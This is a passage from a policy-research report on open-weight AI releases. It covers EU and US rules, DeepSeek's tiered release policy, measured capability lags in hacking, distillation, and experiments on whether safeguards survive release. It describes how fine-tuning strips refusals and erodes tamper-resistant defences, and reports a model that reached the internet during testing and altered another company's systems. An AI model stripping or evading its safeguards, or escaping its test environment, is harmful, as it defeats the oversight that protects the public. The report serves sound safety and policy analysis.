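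Two features of the wording are more troubling. First, the clause requires a comparison of the two models' capabilities but no separate test for each danger. A model could be weaker overall than a downloadable rival but better at, say, designing pathogens. Signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, so a company should not use the exemption in such a case, but the clause itself does not rule it out. Second, the clause does not require that the downloadable model's owner chose to publish it. If thieves posted one company's best model online, every signatory with a weaker model could claim the exemption.

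A second provision of the code reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin. The two models must also have no known differences, for example in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the company need not hire outside evaluators, give independent researchers special access, update its report on the model every six months or publish a summary of that report.

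A company can use another company's open-weight model as the reference only if that model came onto the market before July 2025, or if it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received a report on it. The company must also have all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights. Since most developers keep their training data private, downloading the model will often not be enough. This makes the provision harder to abuse than the security exemption. A company also could not safely treat a hosted model as the reference for an open-weight one just because their scores matched, since the code's list of risk sources includes how a model is released and how easily its safeguards can be removed.

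If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or carry out the assessments they skipped. Six months is slow but workable for a hosted model, whereas the assessment would come too late for an open-weight model.

The EU's definition of systemic risk also changes as the field advances, so in Toner's terms it has a frontier target. It depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so an ability that qualifies in one year may no longer qualify a few years later, even if it is just as dangerous. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter want to keep it this way. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Citing estimates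 that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years, the chairs urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. Either change would keep the rules manageable, but it would also free some developers from them while their models could still do serious damage.

The American state laws, by contrast, exclude the risk of a model giving out information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is something "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general AI model, so a Californian developer cannot remove a danger from its risk assessment by pointing out that a downloadable Chinese model offers the same help. The number of models the laws cover will also grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 calculations by 2027 and over 200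 by 2030.

But because the thresholds are fixed amounts of computing, a new model that matches a covered one with a tenth of the computing, through better methods or distillation, may fall outside all three laws. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only to keep them focused on the frontier.

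### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that bases its release decisions on how a model compares with others. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model's overall ranking does not matter, so a moderately capable model with unusual skill in biology could face the strictest conditions in that area. The EU's security exemption does not treat each risk area separately in this way.

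程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the conditions:

| Tier | Where the model stands in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading hosted models | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
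| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | No publication unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek assesses a model separately for open release and for its hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that, for every model it plans to publish, the company runs tests without the filters used on its own servers. For L2 models, its AI risk management policy also gives priority to safeguards that still work after release. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publishing any model at L2 or above. Its members come from management and from teams including safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts when necessary.

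An example with invented scores shows how the tiers move. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best hosted model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 even though its abilities haven't changed. The upper boundary also moves. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 is in L3 today, but would be in L2 once the best hosted models reached 90. DeepSeek's own releases can also raise the score below which its next model is in L1.

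This procedure applies marginal-risk reasoning, and it could lead to the same gradual accumulation of danger. The policy guards against this in part by requiring assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal contribution, and DeepSeek promises not to proceed with any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If DeepSeek keeps its red lines fixed, they could also provide a limit that does not rise with every rival's release. But the reported conditions require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. A dangerous capability could therefore move into L1 because someone else had published it, and after that only the ordinary assessment would apply.

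DeepSeek also enforces the policy on itself. 刘 notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 程 asks how anyone will quantify the safety margin. However, DeepSeek did commission an independent assessment of its V4-Pro model from the Chinese group Concordia AI, which published the results in November 2026. DeepSeek says that after a release it will monitor public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems.

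### Open models and government review in Washington and Beijing

The US government has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, based on an executive order that let the director of the National Security Agency decide the threshold for covered models. Little else about it is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that the review apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against proposals to restrict Chinese open models.

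The argument about waiting supports the opposite conclusion, because mistakes with open weights are harder to correct. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which offered its Muse Spark 1.1 model through an API and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the apparent exclusion, Meta could avoid review of version 1.2 by publishing its weights, which it cannot reverse.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as DeepSeek now plans to do, and so learn what the public would receive. This would be useful even if no safeguard could survive release. It is therefore a good reply to a common defence of the exclusion, which is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, but this is a weaker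 argument because the host of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail, enforced by hosting sites and cloud companies. That would require a law, since the present programme is formally voluntary. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention.

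China has no statute that sorts open models by danger, but its legal scholars are debating one. At a court-convened meeting in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with the government. Strategic and advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that no one may publish, such as those that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Because Huang's list would name fixed dangers, it would not loosen when a foreign company published an equal model, as DeepSeek's tiers would.

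Cheung and Wang also explain why the Chinese government values open weights. A bank or ministry that runs a model on its own machines can use it with secret data, and no foreign company can cut off the service. A strict licensing system would have to preserve these advantages while keeping the most dangerous models from everyone else, perhaps through private copies for approved institutions, though each additional copy would be another target for thieves. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials who met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on advanced models raised the idea of making the theft or leakage of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

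Even without a statute, the Chinese government can stop a release by legal or other means, so it has evidently accepted the releases so far, Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Webster expects it to intervene only when risks that it cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Officials may also think they can safely wait. If Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, new dangers should appear in the United States first, which would leave time to block a Chinese release. This works only if the Americans notice the danger and make it public within those months.

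The table compares the laws and company policies after each of the three events. "Equal" here means exactly equal, because some clauses apply only when the other model is stronger.

| Text | Whom or what it covers | After open release | After theft | After another developer publishes an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can end the provider's supply but cannot recover copies | No hold on a thief who uses the model privately | The power still applies to each provider |
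| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Incident reports and monitoring continue; the security duty ends | Report within five days | Lighter duties if the published model qualifies as a reference; the security duty continues |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers that train with more than 10^26 calculations | Incident reports continue; the duty to secure unreleased weights ends | Report a theft that results in death or bodily injury | No change |
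| US export rules | Technology sent abroad | Published weights are exempt | No control specific to weights is in force | No change |
| China's draft export controls | AI technology sent abroad | Public technology is exempt | The draft cannot bring back a copy | The exemption covers what is public |
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek's own releases | The company follows reports of misuse | Security measures apply only beforehand | L2 conditions continue until a stronger open model appears |
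| US voluntary review | Developers that take part | Apparently excludes open-weight models | No public rule | No public rule |

### Events before a model reaches the market

A model can also be stolen months before some of these duties begin, while it is still in training or testing. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the market, which the European Commission defines as making them available for the first time. On a narrow reading, the developer of a model stolen before then is not yet its provider, and there is no model on the market for the Commission to withdraw.

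The EU code partly closes this gap. Signatories promise to protect their models and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. Other duties are tied to the launch. A company must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market, and give the AI Office its full report by launch day. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies a shorter one in the meantime. The Office could therefore receive the full report on an open-weight model three weeks after the weights were released.

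California's law starts earlier in some respects. It applies to developers once they begin training a large enough model, and a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. But the public transparency report is due only at deployment, which under the law does not include giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation. A copy may therefore be on another company's computers before the developer has to publish anything about that model.

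An accident during such a test can affect people with no connection to the model. MacCarthy reports that while the outside firm Irregular was testing Muse Spark 1.1 for security, the model reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Under the state definitions, such an event is a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic damage or the model deceiving its developer. The EU code requires signatories to report certain breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. Meta disclosed the breach on August 5, 2026, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public.

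## How fast capabilities reach open models and cheap hardware

The EU's security exemption, DeepSeek's tiers and the time defenders have to prepare all depend on how soon an open-weight model catches up with the best hosted ones. Several groups measured this capability lag in 2026, and their figures range from about two months to more than seven. Capable models also keep getting cheaper to run, so more people can use a model once it is public.

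### Hacking skills in mid-2026

In its July 2026 study, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with hosted models on a set of short tasks and a long simulated attack. Each of the two was a candidate for the strongest open model at hacking when it came out.

The 70 short tasks include finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could typically solve 18. Another 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million *tokens* per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, usually a little shorter than a word. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels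 of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The simulated attack takes place on a *cyber range*, a practice network that a model must break into without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hosted models at hacking.

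AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag strictly applies only to GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated attack. Open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. The gap has probably narrowed, but two models are a small sample for judging a trend.

At the prices their developers advertise, the open models were also much cheaper:

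| What the money buys | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, Opus 4.5 against V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time. V4-Pro's runs on the range were cheaper but also achieved less. But an attacker with $85 could pay for one run of Opus 4.6 or about 70 runs of V4-Pro, and if V4-Pro's failures are partly due to chance, some of those 70 will get further than average.

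AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to get the best out of them. It also ran them through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ from the advertised prices. The range is easier than a well-defended real network because nobody monitors it and alarms have no consequences. AISI gives the range results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stalled attack is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The results apply only to hacking, so they do not show how far open models lag in other fields, such as biology.

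### Kimi K3 against the newest hosted models

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps, so AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat them as quickly. An early test came in July with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated it shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

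*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on a test called ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack, and it earns credit for every stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not reach it for any.

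On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If one success is enough, open models were about three months behind. But the best hosted models were much more reliable, finishing in six or seven attempts out of ten. Nobody could yet calculate the lag for the last stage of exploit development, because no open model had caught up.

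The evaluation was preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The agencies also switched off the hosted models' safeguards to measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would also help develop exploits. A weaker model that helps may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses, so the lag in usable help can be shorter than the lag in ability.

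### Why measurements of the lag disagree

By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several security tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed it level with the best hosted models of 6 to 7 months earlier. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best hosted models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

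AISI counts back from the day an open model came out, while Epoch AI counts back from the day of its analysis, so the gap may only appear to have widened again since AISI's study. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) praised its coding. Counting from August would take about two months off Epoch AI's figure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag in general ability both at an open model's release and on a later date. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, a hosted model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B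 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. All these counts start from hosted models that the public could use, so the true lag is longer if companies had equally good models in private before then.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lag on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise with 18 tests and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. On that predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Cloutier and colleagues consider it a mistake to track models from several years with one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. Once most models score near the top of a test, its results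 no longer show real gaps between them.

Easy tasks can hide a gap in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and DeepSeek's had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which comes from chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Two models can be that close in conversation even if one produces 20 full exploits and the other produces none.

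A developer can also hold back one ability on purpose. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training data and from the practice tasks it used later in training, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*). The 64-day lag in general ability therefore probably understates how far this model trails at hacking. Another company with a similar model may choose not to limit its hacking ability.

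A month of lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At this pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that hosted models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. Under AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every 8 months, the same lag would mean tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

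Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, had solved AISI's hardest range in every run they completed. That range is a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. So even if open models are fewer months behind than in 2025, they can be further behind in capability.

### What cheaper training does to rich and poor developers

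Open-weight models can follow hosted ones this closely only because matching an old model costs less than building it did the first time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how falling costs change who can train what. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware prices determine how many calculations that buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of training methods determines how well the resulting model performs, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve every year. As they do, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers move further ahead (the *performance effect*).

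Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and costs fall at the same rate, a company with $10 million could train an equal model after about 1.7 years, and a group with $100,000 after about 5.2 years. By then the original developer, if it still spends $100 million, could train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. Language models may not follow the rate for image classifiers, so these times are only illustrative.

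Leading AI companies are also increasing their training budgets. By 2023, OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4, about 20 times as much as it spent on GPT-3 three years earlier. Leading companies have also stopped publishing their best training methods, so competitors benefit less from those methods. Both trends strengthen the case for testing the most expensive models, because new dangers should usually appear in those models first, when few companies have such models.

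Some dangers do not follow this pattern. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could be crucial to developing biological weapons. A small laboratory could build such a tool before any large company does. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful, as happened when programs learned to read handwritten digits almost perfectly. Even where the leaders stay ahead, their better models may not protect anyone. A company with the best protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

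The model's initial assumption is that developers can use only what they train themselves, but publishing weights removes that limit. The group with $100,000 does not have to wait five years if a company with $100 million trains an equally capable AI model and publishes the weights. The measured lags are months rather than years because they reflect how quickly the best-funded publisher of weights catches up, and everyone else can use the result the day it is published.

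### The falling price of running a model

People who download a model pay nothing for its training, so their main cost is running it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

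If a task costs C today and the price falls r-fold each year, a user with a budget of B can afford it after t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years. With r = 13, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $10 after ln(100) / ln(13) = 4.61 / 2.56, or about 1.8 years.

How long a capability takes to become 100 times cheaper depends on how new it is. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the quarterly rate slows evenly between those points, the 100-fold fall takes about 1.4 years for a brand-new capability and three years or more for one that is already two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) has a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which gives 2.0 to 2.9 years for the $1,000 task. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive, so people with small budgets may still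 be unable to afford the newest capabilities.

These prices are for reaching a given test score, and they do not measure how fast training costs fall. At the image classifier's rate of 3.8-fold a year, a training run would take about 3.4 years to become 100 times cheaper. The prices are also what companies charge, and a company with patient investors can sell below cost for a while. Exam questions are much shorter than a hacking operation, but AISI's figures suggest that the price of hacking tasks is falling at least as fast. On tasks that both models could solve, GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6 four months later. If that continued, the price would fall about 15-fold a year. V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 after five months.

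### Copying a model through its answers

Other developers can copy part of a model's capabilities even if its weights are secure, because customers receive its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a hosted model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model, but avoids much of the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

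In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. It said the method lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would normally allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Anthropic wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. It knows more than outsiders about how customers use its models, but it also has a commercial reason to stress the problem, because it sells the models that others would be copying.

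Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development.

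That fits the results, but so do other explanations. The leading hosted models became much better at hacking only in April, and a competitor might need more than three months to match that improvement by any method. The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 was public by about June 9, 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about five weeks, which is enough to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If so, the chips might explain some of the performance he attributes to copying.

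GLM-5.2 also counts against the theory that filters on hosted models hold open models back. It matched Opus 4.6 within four months, even on expert hacking tasks. Either Z.AI taught it those skills without relying on a hosted model's answers, or the filters let through enough answers to teach them.

If open developers depend heavily on distillation, hosts could lengthen the lag by checking customers' identities, watching for mass collection of answers and filtering the most dangerous material. If those developers rely mainly on their own research and chips, the same measures would annoy customers and gain defenders very little time. The public evidence does not settle how much open developers depend on distillation, and the degree could well differ from one developer to another.

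### Having a model and being able to run it

Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would take up 18 chips. At the price that Solaiman and colleagues give for Llama's eight chips, these would cost about $450,000, before servers and electricity.

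Most users do not need their own chips, because other companies run open models for them. One such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. These hosts make an open model nearly as easy to use as a closed one. Unlike the model's developer, they can monitor what customers do and close their accounts. Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some influence over them. A company that runs the model only for internal use does not need this agreement.

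The cost of hardware therefore mainly hinders people who want to run a powerful model where nobody can see them. Better small models will remove this barrier long before a home computer can hold 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less, a shorter lag than the couple of years in Toner's account. The best hosted models reached Kimi K3's general score about three months before its weights came out. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a model running on a gaming computer should match that score by about April 2027, nine months after the weights came out.

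The ability to carry out long attacks may take longer to reach home computers than general scores do. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's range than on the short tasks, and a much smaller model could fail even earlier in a long attack. Home computers are also limited by speed. If one could read and write 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt at The Last Ones that used its full limit of 100 million tokens would take about 28 hours, which a patient criminal with one target could manage. A thousand such attempts would take more than three years, so a gang with a thousand targets would need a data centre.

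Data centres are growing too. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Legitimate customers will use most of this capacity, but as it grows, there are more places where someone could rent enough machines for a large attack, and more companies that would have to notice them doing so.

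## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive release

If a safeguard built into a model's weights still worked after release, testing the model beforehand would remain partly useful, because a regulator could check it once and expect the result to hold for every copy. Researchers have tried both training finished models to resist tampering and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out has worked much better, though the evidence comes mainly from biology and small models.

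### Refusals and attempts to make them last

A *step* of fine-tuning is one adjustment of a model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. Researchers usually measure a safeguard by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning it withstands, and refusal training withstands only a handful. Customers can even remove refusals by accident while adapting a model to harmless documents. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so many users do not need to do the fine-tuning themselves.

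Some open models have few refusals to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in biology that can serve both medicine and weapons, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last by rehearsing the attack. In their method, called TAR, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model during training to bring back forbidden knowledge. The method then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have gone worse. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

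λ₁ × (average success of simulated attacks on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary abilities in θ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Without the second part, the method could defeat every attacker by filling the model with noise.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on how they measured an attack's success. With one measure, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. With another, the disruption lasted the whole simulation. They then tried up to 26 attacks on the finished models and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps.

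Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise. Repeating an attack with different random numbers, or changing small details of the set-up, was enough to overturn the original conclusions. They warn that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. A regulator who had approved a release because of the original tests would have relied on protection that failed under slightly different conditions.

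*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines how well these defences hold up once the testing problems are fixed. It catalogues fifteen defences, re-tests six, and argues that they erode as fine-tuning continues. The attacker alone decides how long to continue. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that even the best of these safeguards last several hundred steps at most when outside teams attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

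### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning a finished model tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it, which may be why the knowledge returns so quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep material relevant to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. A first filter searched the training documents for terms common in research relevant to such threats. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training collection. A gentler version passed suspicious documents from the last phase of training to a small language model, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

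O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on harmless expert knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the test, because choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so a model could score well above chance without any knowledge of biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a version that never presents the possible answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

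The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not bring the knowledge back either. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding biology papers that another AI model had rewritten with false information to the training data. This often increased the models' scores instead, perhaps because the false papers still made them familiar with the subject.

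Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot for this field but a small obstacle for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used in the model's original training. Attackers could do much more fine-tuning and still spend far less than they would on training their own model.

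O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material could be the real obstacle for attackers. The documents and test questions they used were fairly harmless, yet had cost their makers over $200,000. Dangerous material would be harder to collect, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on an online forum, argues that once attackers have an AI model that can help with the engineering, a safeguard mostly raises their costs. The model's help might also make the training material cheaper to assemble.

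The safeguards therefore help by adding delay and expense. That could still stop a lone amateur, but it would matter less to a state, which can hire biologists.

### When the information comes from outside

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. *Circuit breaking*, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, prevented them from using it this way. But no model withstood supplied information combined with further fine-tuning, even with both filtering and circuit breaking.

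It is hard to tell how much this weakness matters. The test was deliberately easy, since a non-expert could find the answer in the summary. Someone planning an attack would have to find the right papers, notice which ones are wrong and combine them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could read the same papers without a model. A model that reads thousands of papers quickly might still help considerably, even without prior knowledge of the subject. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large ones.

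Filtering also works poorly against behaviour that requires little knowledge. Other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce insults without precise facts, while its knowledge of virology comes from a small share of its training documents.

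### Testing the most dangerous version

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranked the available methods by the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers. The two they considered especially important were choosing training data carefully and running full-access audits, in which testers can modify a model as an attacker would.

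OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 show why such access matters. The model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be as good at biology as possible scored above the expert benchmark of about 20%. Testing only the version meant for release would have missed this capability.

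In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build an equal model from scratch. They made one modified version of the model for biology and another for hacking, and kept both private. Removing the refusals did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities.

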